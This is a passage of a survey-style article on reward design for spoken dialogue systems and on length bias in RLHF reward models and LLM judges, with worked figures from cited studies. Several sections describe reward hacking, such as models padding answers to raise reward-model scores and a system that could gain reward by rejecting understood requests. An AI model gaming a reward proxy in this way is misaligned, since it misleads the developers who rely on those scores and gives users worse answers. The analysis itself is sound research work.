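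The plateau also doesn't identify a single correct weight. In the date example, any turn penalty below 3 led to the same two questions, and a range of weights can be equally good in the restaurant task for the same reason. Stopping near the start of the plateau also reflects a preference for pursuing success for almost as long as it keeps rising. A designer who cared more about callers' time could stop earlier on the slope, and the curves would not show that this was wrong, because they measure success and turns in simulation, not how irritating the extra turns are. With a bonus of 47, asking a caller to repeat something increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by slightly more than two percentage points, but a caller who has already repeated it twice may not think the extra turn is worthwhile.

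Training one policy for many weightings addresses Paek's complaint about fixed rewards, because the weights can change without retraining. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019) developed this idea and tested it on a dialogue task, again with 15% simulated errors and 3,000 training sessions. Its system receives the turn penalty and success reward as separate numbers and responds according to the user's stated preference between them. Real callers don't have a numerical preference in mind, so it still has to be inferred. More recent systems can have more goals to weigh. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) also rewards positive emotions in the user, and combines this reward with those for success and efficiency through a mixing parameter that also has to be set.

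### Training on success alone

A designer can also leave out the turn cost, as in NJFun, the New Jersey leisure guide. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2000) gave the system +1 if it searched the database for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's task, and −1 otherwise. The MIT lecture's version gives 0 instead of −1 for failure, but the best policy is the same.

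The weight on turns here is zero, so any rise in the chance of success justifies another turn. Without some limit, such a system could question a caller indefinitely. Singh and colleagues set the limits by rule. NJFun asked for each item at most twice, then moved on and searched without it. It also could not say goodbye in the opening state. The developers explained this restriction by pointing to Levin and colleagues' simulations, where the system had that option. Learning decided only how open a question should be and whether to confirm an answer. That still left 42 situations with two options each, or about four trillion possible policies. The training dialogues contained 3 to 11 caller utterances each.

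The callers were AT&T employees from outside the project, 54 in training and 21 in the test, with six tasks each. The learned policy opened with a broad question such as "How may I help you?", switched to narrower ones when it had to ask again, and mostly confirmed answers that the recogniser was unsure about. The rise in task completion from 52% to 64% was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). A second measure, which gave partial credit for incomplete but correct searches, rose from 1.72 to 2.18 on a scale from −1 to 3, a statistically significant increase.

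Callers did not like the system any better. Their average rating of how easy it was to find a place barely changed, from 3.38 to 3.39 out of 5, and their willingness to use it regularly went from 2.87 to 2.72, which could be chance. Extreme opinions, both good and bad, became rarer, which Singh and colleagues could not explain. The benefit also depended on experience. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on callers' last four tasks and fell from 66% to 55% on their first two, though the fall was not significant. Singh and colleagues suggested that giving each caller six tasks had made the policy favour people who already knew the system. A designer who expects mostly first-time callers might reasonably prefer the untrained version.

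Extra turns carried no penalty, but they did not automatically bring more success. The training system chose at random, so some of its dialogues happened to follow simple fixed policies, and Singh and colleagues used those dialogues to estimate how the policies would do. Always asking narrow questions and always confirming the answers averaged −0.6, the worst of the five policies they tried. Always asking broad questions and confirming averaged 0.27, and the learned policy averaged 0.67. These estimates rest on 5, 11 and 12 dialogues respectively. The estimate for the learned policy is also too high, because the algorithm had picked that policy to fit the training dialogues. With new callers, the policy averaged only 0.27. The comparison between the training and test systems omits dialogue length, so it doesn't show whether the extra success came with longer calls.

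### Prices in money

Levin and colleagues proposed avoiding arbitrary weights by expressing every cost in money. A company that pays for telephone lines and staff can look up what a minute costs and what a completed call saves.

At least one company put a scheme of this kind into practice on a large scale. Suendermann and Pieraccini (2012), in *One Year of Contender*, describe automated telephone systems that helped cable customers with faulty television and internet connections. At certain points in a call, the software chose at random between alternatives, such as different orders of steps for rebooting a cable box, and gradually sent more calls to whichever was earning the higher reward. Within about a year, 233 of these live experiments had processed 39 million calls. The ten most effective gained about 100,000 automated calls a month, an upper bound because it compares the best alternative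 with the worst. The reward was

R = T_A × A − T

Here A is the share of calls the system resolved without a human agent, T is the average length of a call, and T_A converts one into the other.

The company's patent, *System and method for optimizing call flows of a spoken dialog system* (Suendermann, Liscombe and colleagues, 2014), calculates T_A for an example. A human agent costs $12.50 per successfully handled call, and the automated system costs $0.15 a minute, so T_A is $12.50 divided by $0.15, or about 83 minutes (5,000 seconds). An extra minute is worthwhile if it raises the chance of resolving the call by 60/5,000, or 1.2 percentage points. A 20-minute call pays for itself if its chance of success is more than 24%.

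This weighting penalizes turns far less, relative to success, than the restaurant reward does. If a turn takes 15 seconds, the company should accept one that raises the success rate by 0.3 points, whereas under the restaurant reward a turn must raise it by five points to be worthwhile. Neither figure is wrong by its own standard, since the patent's follows from agents being expensive and computers cheap, and the restaurant figure is a convention that Ultes and colleagues kept for consistency with earlier work.

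The money calculation leaves out the caller's time, because the company doesn't pay for it. If callers valued their time at 25 cents a minute, or $15 an hour, a minute would cost 40 cents in total and would have to add 3.2 points of success instead of 1.2. Success is also worth something to the caller, beyond the agent's fee it saves, but that amount doesn't appear on any invoice. The choice of T_A also relies on intuition. According to the patent, it depends on how important each client company considers automation relative to call length.

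Suendermann and Pieraccini knew of methods for predicting callers' experience from measurable features of a call, but reported that clients often insisted on measures tied directly to savings. The patent partly defends these measures on the grounds that people generally prefer to complete a task and to do it quickly, so automation and short calls should go together with a good experience. The NJFun results are a little evidence against relying on that, since callers completed more tasks with the learned policy but rated it no higher.

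## Learning the weights from users of dialogue systems

A designer can also learn the weights from callers, by asking them to rate the system just after using it and estimating how much a failed task or an extra turn lowered their ratings. Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed this in *PARADISE* (1997), twenty-five years before InstructGPT.

They started from a comparison of two train timetable systems. One confirmed each item with a separate question. The other included its confirmations in the next question, for example by asking what time the caller wanted to leave Merano for Milan. The first system succeeded more often, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and the researchers who compared them could not tell which difference mattered more.

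The PARADISE formula scores a dialogue as

performance = α × N(κ) − w₁ × N(c₁) − w₂ × N(c₂) − …

Here κ measures success, and is 1 if the caller and the system exchanged all the right information and 0 if they did no better than chance. Each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number of repairs, which are utterances used to sort out a misunderstanding. N converts each measure into standard deviations above or below its average, which makes the weights comparable. Linear regression finds the α and w values that best predict callers' satisfaction ratings. The formula can then score new dialogues without a questionnaire.

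Walker and colleagues demonstrated the method on made-up data for sixteen callers, eight per system, with satisfaction from 1 to 6. Only success and repairs turned out to be significant, which left

performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

Length received no weight. The less reliable but quicker system scored higher, 0.44 to −0.44, because its callers had to make far fewer repairs, although the difference was just short of statistical significance.

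### When length stands in for errors

Length dropped out partly because it carried almost the same information as repairs (their correlation was 0.91). If the evaluators had counted utterances but not repairs, the regression on the same sixteen callers would have given success a weight of 0.23 and length a weight of −0.81. This version explains about 87% of the variation in satisfaction, compared with 92% for the original, so the evaluators would not have noticed from the fit that something was missing.

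Dialogues about a task are prone to this problem because misunderstandings add turns. Long calls have often gone wrong, and a caller who gives one a low rating may have minded the errors rather than the length. In a smaller invented example, a call takes four turns if all goes well, each misunderstanding adds two, and some callers ask an extra question that also takes two. Satisfaction is 5 minus the number of misunderstandings, so callers don't mind length.

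| Call | Misunderstandings | Extra question | Turns | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | no | 4 | 5 |
| B | 0 | yes | 6 | 5 |
| C | 1 | no | 6 | 4 |
| D | 1 | yes | 8 | 4 |
| E | 2 | no | 8 | 3 |
| F | 2 | yes | 10 | 3 |

In a regression of satisfaction on turns alone, each additional turn lowers the predicted rating by 0.36 points. But calls with the same number of misunderstandings have the same rating, whatever their length. When the regression also includes misunderstandings, their weight is −1 and the weight on turns is exactly 0.

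The wrong weight would do harm if a system learned from it. Suppose a confirmation takes one turn and prevents a misunderstanding one time in five. It raises expected satisfaction by 0.2 points, so the system should ask. But the confirmation adds one turn and saves an average of only 0.4 turns of repair, so under the length-only reward it loses about 0.22 points. A system trained on that reward would skip confirmations unless they prevented a misunderstanding more than half the time. Callers, who had complained only about mistakes, would get shorter calls with more mistakes.

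Adding errors to the regression solves the problem only if someone has measured them and there are enough calls like B and D, which are long for some harmless reason. If nearly every long call is long because of repairs, we can't tell from the data how callers would feel about a long call without repairs.

### An email system trained on satisfaction

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2000) used PARADISE to train ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone. ELVIS had to choose whether to lead the conversation by asking for one item at a time ("Which sender?") or let callers put a whole request into one sentence. It also chose how to summarise a folder and how to present several matching messages.

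For training, 73 people held three dialogues each with a version that chose at random, and filled in a questionnaire after each one. The candidate measures included elapsed time and the number of turns, but the regression selected neither:

reward = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

All four terms are on the normalised scale. Completion is whether the caller reported finishing the task, recognition is how well the system understood the caller, and interruptions and rejections are counted relative to the length of the dialogue. A rejection is a reply such as "Sorry, I didn't understand." The formula explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction.

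ELVIS learned to lead the conversation, although system-led dialogues in the training data took three more system turns than the others (24.2 against 21.2). Recognition was much better in the system-led dialogues, and satisfaction was 28.9 instead of 25.0 on a scale from 8 to 40. The usual restaurant reward, which gives 20 points for success and subtracts 1 per turn, would probably have led to the opposite choice. Completion was seven percentage points higher in the system-led dialogues, which would add 1.4 points, but the three extra turns would subtract 3.

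Six new callers then tested the learned policy in 18 dialogues. Average satisfaction rose from 27.5 in training to 31.7, and the number of user turns rose from 20.0 to 25.8. The increase in satisfaction was barely statistically significant, and with so few people it could depend heavily on who took part. Still, these callers were not put off by calls that lasted almost a minute longer.

The positive weight on rejections shows a danger of using such a formula as a reward. Callers may have preferred "Sorry, I didn't understand" to a system that acted on something it had misheard. But a system free to choose when to reject could raise its score by rejecting requests it had understood. The regression describes past dialogues, and a system that learns from the resulting formula will produce different ones. ELVIS could not exploit the weight in this way, because its developers had fixed how it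 handled rejections.

Weights learned from one system also may not suit another. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), weights fitted on one system and applied to another gave much better predictions for TOOT, a train timetable system, than for ANNIE, which handled voice dialling and messages. The method also failed to distinguish between groups of users, so it doesn't answer Paek's objection that one fixed reward can't suit every caller.

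### The cost of waiting

Even a conversation without errors takes time, and people may reasonably dislike spending it. The trap described above makes a negative weight on length hard to interpret, but the true weight may still be negative.

Researchers disagree about how closely efficiency and user satisfaction are related in software generally. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) cites a meta-analysis by Hornbæk and Law in which efficiency, effectiveness and satisfaction had an average correlation of only about 0.2. *Predicting Post-Task User Satisfaction With Weibull Analysis of Task Completion Times* describes a continuing dispute between researchers who concluded that efficiency and satisfaction were independent and others who found strong correlations.

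Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, provide better evidence for dialogue systems. They wanted to train a music player for cars before any working version existed, so they ran a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a hidden person plays the system and the user believes it is a machine. Six such wizards served 21 people in a driving simulator. To imitate speech recognition errors, a program deleted words from 40% of what the wizards saw of the users' requests. Afterwards, users rated how easy the task had been, and a regression gave the reward

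reward = −20.2 × turns + 11.8 × task completion + 8.7 × presentation score

The presentation score came from users' opinions of how the system combined speech with on-screen lists. In the sample dialogues, a completed task earns 118 points, so a turn has to raise the chance of completion by about 17 percentage points to be worthwhile, compared with only five under the restaurant reward. The trap may explain this high turn penalty, because the deleted words caused misunderstandings and the regression had no term for them. The regression also explained only 14% of the variation in ratings.

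The system trained on this reward with simulated users asked fewer questions and showed a list as soon as it was short enough. Rieser and Lemon compared it with a system that imitated the average wizard. In simulation, the trained system took 5.9 turns instead of 8.4 and displayed about 11 items instead of 61. They then tested both systems with 17 people, who each completed twelve tasks by typing. The trained system took 5.1 turns instead of 5.9, and the average rating for ease rose from 4.8 to 5.5. The better ratings can't be attributed to shorter dialogues alone, because the trained system also showed people 9 songs at a time instead of 52.

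The most useful result on waiting came when Rieser and Lemon refitted the regression to the new ratings. Length had a clear negative weight for both systems, −0.34 for the imitation and −0.36 for the trained one. Neither recognition errors nor task failure could explain this, because typing had removed the recognition errors and people had completed almost every task. These regressions also explained much more of the variation in ratings than before, about half.

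This is good evidence that turns themselves lower users' ratings, but it doesn't show how much a useful turn lowers them. Both systems had learned to allow for noise, so they repeatedly asked users to confirm what they had typed. Users may have minded these pointless confirmations more than they would have minded a helpful question. Some songs may also have been harder to find, which would both lengthen the dialogue and lower the rating for ease. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to add harmless turns to randomly chosen dialogues and see whether the ratings fell.

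The same difficulty arises with language models. *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) applied PARADISE to 32 dialogues in which programmers used GitHub's Copilot to check whether a health records program met privacy requirements. Satisfaction fell with the average number of words per reply (a weight of −0.58) and with the number of turns that supplied information (−0.49). It rose when the assistant took the initiative (0.42). The formula leaves out the total number of turns, but about nine in ten turns supplied information, and the two counts had a correlation of 0.98. The regression therefore can't show whether people disliked the information or the extra turns. With 21 possible predictors and only 32 dialogues, the exact weights are also uncertain.

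That formula does not include success either. The programmers mostly agreed with the assistant's answers, although these often differed from the experts'. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn against training an assistant on their formula, because it would make wrong answers more convincing rather than less common. A caller to an email system can usually tell whether it found the right message, but a programmer who asks for an expert judgement may not know that the answer is wrong.

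### Learning to recognise success

Ratings can also be unreliable on the simpler question of whether a dialogue succeeded. Researchers who pay people to call a restaurant system with a set task can check the result against that task. But callers forget parts of the task, such as asking for the phone number, and then report success although the check records a failure. Some worry that a negative answer will affect their pay, and others are too polite to give one. Real customers have no set task to check against, and often hang up without answering questions.

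The Cambridge researchers had dealt with this by discarding every dialogue in which the caller's rating and the check disagreed. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, replaced both the rating and the check with a neural network. They trained it on simulated dialogues, where the goal is known, to predict success from what happened at each turn. After training on 18,000 of these dialogues, it was right on more than 93% of new simulated ones.

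Su and colleagues then used the network's output as the reward signal in 500 dialogues with paid callers. The old method needed about 850 dialogues to obtain 500 usable ones. In a later test, callers reported success in 89.5% of dialogues with the network-trained system and 84.9% with the system trained by the old method. That gap could be chance, but the network-trained system did at least as well with far less data. They had trained the network to recognise success, but they kept the usual success bonus and turn penalty.

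A network trained in simulation can learn patterns specific to the simulator, including the link between length and failure. In the 2018 follow-up, Su and colleagues found that failed simulated dialogues mostly ran to the limit of 30 turns, while real callers hung up when they lost patience, so their failed dialogues came in all lengths. The turn number was one of the network's inputs, so the network could have learned to treat a long dialogue as a failed one. The system would then have been penalized for length twice, through the turn penalty and through a lost bonus. The experiments don't test for this.

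The follow-up also tried learning from the callers themselves. It used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction with a measure of its uncertainty. The system asked for a rating only when the prediction was uncertain, and the method accounted for the chance that the rating was wrong. Over three training runs with 2,550 dialogues in total, the system asked for 454 ratings.

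Between the 500th and 850th dialogues of training, callers reported success 90.9% of the time with this system and 87.1% with one trained directly on everybody's ratings, a statistically significant difference. However, the method tended to overestimate success. When the system did not ask for a rating, the method recognised only about half of the dialogues that callers considered failures, and the system received the success bonus for the rest.

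### Satisfaction and irritation as rewards

A success bonus treats a smooth call and an exasperating one alike if both end with the right restaurant. Ultes and Maier (2021), in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*, added a second term for the quality of the interaction:

reward = w × 20 × success + (1 − w) × 5 × (quality − 1) − number of turns

Quality runs from 1 to 5, so each of the first two terms is at most 20 before weighting. The scores came from a program trained on 200 calls to a bus information line in Pittsburgh. Three experts had rated those calls turn by turn. Experts' ratings vary less than callers' own, but they measure what an observer thinks of the service. Ultes and Maier also tried a version that rewards quality only if the task succeeds.

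The restaurant systems were trained with simulated callers who volunteered little information, at a 15% error rate and with different values of w. Putting all the weight on success gave a 90% success rate and an average quality of 1.96. Putting it all on quality lowered the success rate to 78% and raised average quality to 2.58. A weight of 0.6 on success gave an 88% success rate and an average quality of 2.34. In the version that required success, the same weight gave the same success rate and an average quality of 2.54.

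Dialogues stayed between about 7.4 and 7.9 turns long, but with more weight on quality, the system asked for more confirmations in situations where the success-oriented system asked for new information. This suggests that callers are more satisfied when the system confirms more often. But no callers took part, and a program trained on bus enquiries may rate conversations about restaurants inaccurately. Ultes and Maier also kept the turn penalty at 1, so the experiment doesn't show which penalty would satisfy people most.

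If callers mind some turns more than others, a designer can penalize those turns more. Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, did this for a simulated bus information service. Their ordinary reward was 20 for success, −10 for failure and −1 for each turn along the way. In their alternative reward, the score for a turn depended on the caller's mood, which a program estimated from signs such as interruptions and repeated questions. The program was trained on 517 hand-labelled turns from real calls. A turn that certainly annoyed the caller scored −5, and one that certainly pleased them scored 10. Where no similar real call was available, a repeated question scored −2.5 and any other turn scored −1. An interruption subtracted 1 more.

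With this reward, the dialogues became shorter and the success rate rose from 92.4% to 94.3%. Unlike a uniform turn penalty, it penalized repeated questions most heavily. But when Shi and Yu raised the penalty for a repeated question to 10, success dropped sharply, presumably because a system sometimes has to repeat a question when it didn't understand the answer.

It is less clear that responding to callers' moods produced the improvement. A simpler version of the program looked for a similar moment in the real calls and, if it found none, used the mood from a randomly chosen one. It found a match for only 36% of turns, yet it also shortened the dialogues and reached 93.8%, most of the full gain. Since the turn penalty was up to five times larger when a caller was annoyed, even randomly assigned moods could raise the average penalty. Shi and Yu did not test a higher uniform penalty, which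 would show how much of the benefit came from penalizing the right turns.

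## How learned reward models come to favour long answers

In the telephone systems, calls with misunderstandings ran long, so a regression on callers' ratings could attribute to length the dissatisfaction that errors had caused. A reward model trained on comparisons between a language model's answers can have the opposite problem. People want answers that cover more of the question, and these usually take more words, so the model can end up rewarding length itself.

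When people compare two answers, they choose the longer one somewhat more often. A reward model trained on these choices learns to use length because length is easier to detect than quality. The language model then writes longer answers because that is the easiest way to raise its score.

### A slight preference in the data

The preference for longer answers in these datasets is small. In the three that Singhal and colleagues studied, the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of comparisons for general questions (WebGPT), 59.6% for Stack Exchange answers (Stack) and 63.1% for synthetic conversations (RLCD). *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports 58% for a test set drawn from Anthropic's preference data.

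Longer answers deserve some of this preference. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) checked how length affected its own grading and found that longer answers generally scored higher under two methods. When a grader compared whole answers, the longer ones were typically more detailed and so better, provided they stayed on topic. When a grader worked through a list of required points, longer answers had more chances to contain the right keywords, and the grader often gave credit for a keyword even in the wrong context, so they could score higher without being better.

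A preference for information can turn into a preference for length. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers. In 40 pairs the longer answer contains more useful information, and it wins 30 times. In the other 60 the extra words are padding, and the raters split evenly. The longer answer wins 60 of the 100 comparisons, although the raters gave no credit for padding. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that could detect useful information would give the more informative answers a lead of 1.10 points and the padded ones no lead. A reward model that could detect only length would give every longer answer a lead of 0.41.

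### Why the reward model settles on length

Real reward models can detect more than length, but it is often hard to train them to recognise what makes an answer good. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models that agreed with the preference label on 61.5% of new pairs for WebGPT, 70% for Stack and 80% for RLCD. Always choosing the longer answer would have been right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, so the reward model was only about six points more accurate than that rule.

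Over several rounds of training, the team tracked the gap between the reward models' scores for the preferred and rejected answers in each training example. For most examples the gap stayed near zero. It was large mainly when the preferred answer was longer. When a model scored the rejected answer much higher, that answer was nearly always the longer one. A small set of easy examples, in which the longer answer was the preferred one, seems to have had a disproportionate influence on training.

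*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that length is easy to detect from a reward model's internal activity. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers on this activity alone to tell wordy solutions to maths problems from concise ones. For four of the five reward models studied, the classifier ranked a wordy solution above a concise one at least 99.6% of the time. The same reward models were much worse at identifying which of two solutions was correct.

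An ordinary accuracy test can miss a reward model's reliance on length. On the Anthropic test set, always choosing the longer answer would be 58% accurate overall, but it would be right on every pair where people preferred the longer answer and wrong on all the others. Zhao and colleagues therefore report accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair. A large gap between the two suggests that the model is relying on length.

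A language model can lengthen an answer more easily than it can improve the reasoning behind it. Gaining points for accuracy may require knowledge or reasoning skills that the model lacks, but it can always add another sentence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the ways models exploit flawed rewards, gives this difference in difficulty as the general reason why training amplifies surface features such as wordiness.

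### From 60% to 25,000 to 1

Training can turn a modest preference into an extreme one. Suppose two answers to a question are equally good, and the longer one wins 60% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives it a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. The effect of this lead on training depends on λ, the strength of the KL penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, state the known formula for the ideal result:

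new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(score/λ)

The odds of the longer answer against the shorter one therefore grow by a factor of e^(lead/λ). At λ = 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used in their standard runs, the exponent is 0.405/0.04, or about 10.1, and the factor is about 25,000. If the starting model wrote the two answers equally often, the ideal trained model would write the shorter one about once in 25,000, even though 40% of raters preferred it.

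A stronger KL penalty sharply reduces the effect. Training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 29 at λ = 0.12, but by only 1.5 at λ = 1. A factor of 1.5 would reproduce the raters' split of 60 to 40 only if the starting model wrote both answers equally often. If it wrote the longer answer only 20% of the time, the same factor would raise that answer's share to 27%, far below the raters' 60%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces this mismatch to using a starting model as an anchor, and shows that replacing the KL divergence with a related measure doesn't remove it.

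The size of the scores also matters in RLHF, unlike in the restaurant system, where doubling both the success bonus and the turn cost left the best policy unchanged. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying every score by a number has the same effect as dividing λ by that number. If every score doubled, the reward model would rank all answers exactly as before, but the factor of 25,000 would rise to more than 600 million.

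Real training stops far short of this optimum. The formula describes the result of unlimited optimisation, whereas Singhal and colleagues usually trained for 150 to 200 steps and saw no general improvement in runs of up to 400. They also capped the length of answers during training, at 156 tokens for WebGPT and RLCD and 256 for Stack. Zhao and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with length only among short answers, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest. Finally, the algorithm learns by comparing answers that the model writes. Once nearly all of them are long, there are few short ones to compare them with, so the pressure to lengthen answers further is weak.

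### The experiments of 2023

Researchers had known for years that RLHF made answers longer, but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO, the usual training algorithm at the time. Singhal and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) asked how much of the apparent improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They started from versions of Llama-7B, a small open model, already trained to follow instructions.

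| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, standard RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins against the starting model, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

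"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" separates length from other improvements by sorting answers into groups 20 tokens wide and comparing reward scores before and after training within each group. If RLHF had taught the model to write better answers of the same length, the scores within groups would have risen by nearly as much as the overall average. On WebGPT they barely rose. Almost the whole gain came from the model writing longer answers, which already scored higher before training.

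The 2% figure needs some care because the WebGPT model's answers had grown so much that few fell into the same length groups as the old ones. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, the share was 15%. The share for Stack is higher partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow. The method also attributes to length the benefit of anything that makes answers longer. If a model learned to give two reasons instead of one, the benefit of the second reason would appear as a move to a longer group, just as padding would.

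In the next experiment, the team threw away the reward model and rewarded length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The WebGPT target was 156 tokens, so an answer of that length scored 1, and one of 78 or 234 tokens scored 0.5. The formula does not depend on the question, yet models trained with it did about as well as those trained with standard RLHF. Their win rates come from a panel of annotators simulated with OpenAI's models, which may favour length.

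That possible favouritism can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of the standard RLHF model's, yet its win rate was within two points. Sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Dropping the KL penalty from the length-only training also made answers longer without making them more successful on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty steered the model away from repetitive filler, so it had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. The experiment therefore shows that training with these reward models achieved little beyond what a length target could, but it doesn't show that the trained models had learned only to pad.

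One pair of sample answers shows how hard it is to separate length from quality. On a multiple-choice question about which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After RLHF, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed every other option in several more sentences, with some doubtful physics. The longer answer is better, but the improvement comes from the correct choice in its first line.

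### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues then tried to prevent the increase in length. Tripling λ to 0.12 cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 to 120 tokens, but these answers won only 45% of comparisons with those of the standard RLHF model. The starting model had won 42%, so most of the benefit of RLHF was gone. Rescaling the scores during training worked better on WebGPT, where answers averaged 128 tokens and won 49% of comparisons, but on RLCD the win rate fell to 41%. Wherever a change to the training algorithm worked at all, answers were still longer than the starting model's.

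The most direct remedy was a length penalty, which resembles a turn penalty. It lowered the score by one standard deviation for every 100 tokens on WebGPT, 200 on Stack and 50 on RLCD. On WebGPT and Stack, training failed to converge, meaning the reward did not rise. On RLCD it converged, and the average answer had 72 tokens instead of 94, but the model won only 44% of comparisons with standard RLHF. Leaving long answers out of the training updates also failed on two of the three datasets.

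A turn cost usually leaves the restaurant system with a reward to learn from, because the success bonus is separate. A reward model's score, however, mixes length and quality. If most of the score the language model can easily gain comes from length, a penalty that cancels this gain leaves it with little to learn from.

Changing the preference data had more effect on Stack, where the team removed examples until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at every difference in length. The resulting model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with the starting model's 203, and won 57% of comparisons with standard RLHF. But on WebGPT, balancing the data reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, it only lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.67 to 0.62, so balancing how often long and short answers win doesn't guarantee an unbiased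 reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also lengthened answers on all three datasets, so the problem was not specific to PPO. On WebGPT, answers grew from 100 to 164 tokens. However, a reward model trained to judge harmlessness instead of helpfulness had a correlation with length of about −0.3, and training on it did not lengthen answers. This makes sense because a short refusal is often harmless.

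### Newer reward models can lean the other way

These experiments used small models from 2023, and developers have since tried to build reward models without the bias. Fein and colleagues tested how well these attempts had worked. They collected three solutions to each of a set of primary-school maths questions: a concise correct one of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a wordy rewrite of the correct one, averaging 477 words. A reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is concise or wordy.

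The first two columns of numbers below give the results. The remaining columns give the correlation between score and length on other sets of answers, where a positive number means longer answers scored higher.

| Reward model | Prefers concise correct answer | Prefers wordy correct answer | Correlation, mixed questions | Correlation, same open question | Correlation, same maths question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
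| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, favoured long answers. It couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were similar in length, but it mostly chose the correct one when it was much longer. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was wordy. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points and preferred the incorrect solution for almost half the questions. Its developers and those of the Skywork models had selected training data to remove the preference for wordy answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. If the rewriting introduced mistakes or made some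 solutions hard to follow, a bias against length doesn't explain the whole drop.

The other columns give reason to doubt that the newer models simply prefer short answers. On RewardBench 2, a general test for reward models, all five gave higher scores to longer answers. This correlation pools answers to different questions, so it may partly reflect questions whose answers tend to be both longer and better. Comparing answers to the same question is fairer. On open questions from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, four of the five still tended to score longer answers higher, while AllenAI-Llama-8B slightly favoured shorter ones. On maths questions, the four newer models' scores for ordinary answers had almost no correlation with length, although these models gave lower scores to deliberately wordy answers.

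Whether a reward model favours long or short answers now depends on the model, the task and the way of measuring the bias. The bias also seems to have become weaker. Singhal and colleagues measured correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 among answers to the same prompt, while the largest on open questions in the newer study was 0.17. But the 0.17 comes from DeBERTa, a 2023 model with no correction for length, so the difference between the studies must come partly from the answers they used.

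A weak bias can matter under strong optimisation, as the calculation with a lead of 0.41 showed, and this would also be true of a bias towards short answers. If a reward model gave the shorter of two equally good answers the same lead, then with λ at 0.04 the longer one would almost disappear, even for people who wanted the explanation.

### Automated judges

Many developers now use a language model instead of people to compare answers, either to label training data or to measure which of two models is better. If this judge favours long answers, a reward model trained on its labels learns the same bias, and a test that uses the same judge may then count the extra length as progress.

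LLM judges differ widely in how much they favour longer answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five of them 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, the two negative scores could be due to chance.

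Results from other tests differ on how common the bias is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of conversations. However, it used a different measure and only one set of instructions to the judges, and it warns against concluding that the bias has gone. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that can also process images were more easily swayed by a wordier answer with the same meaning than by the order of the answers.

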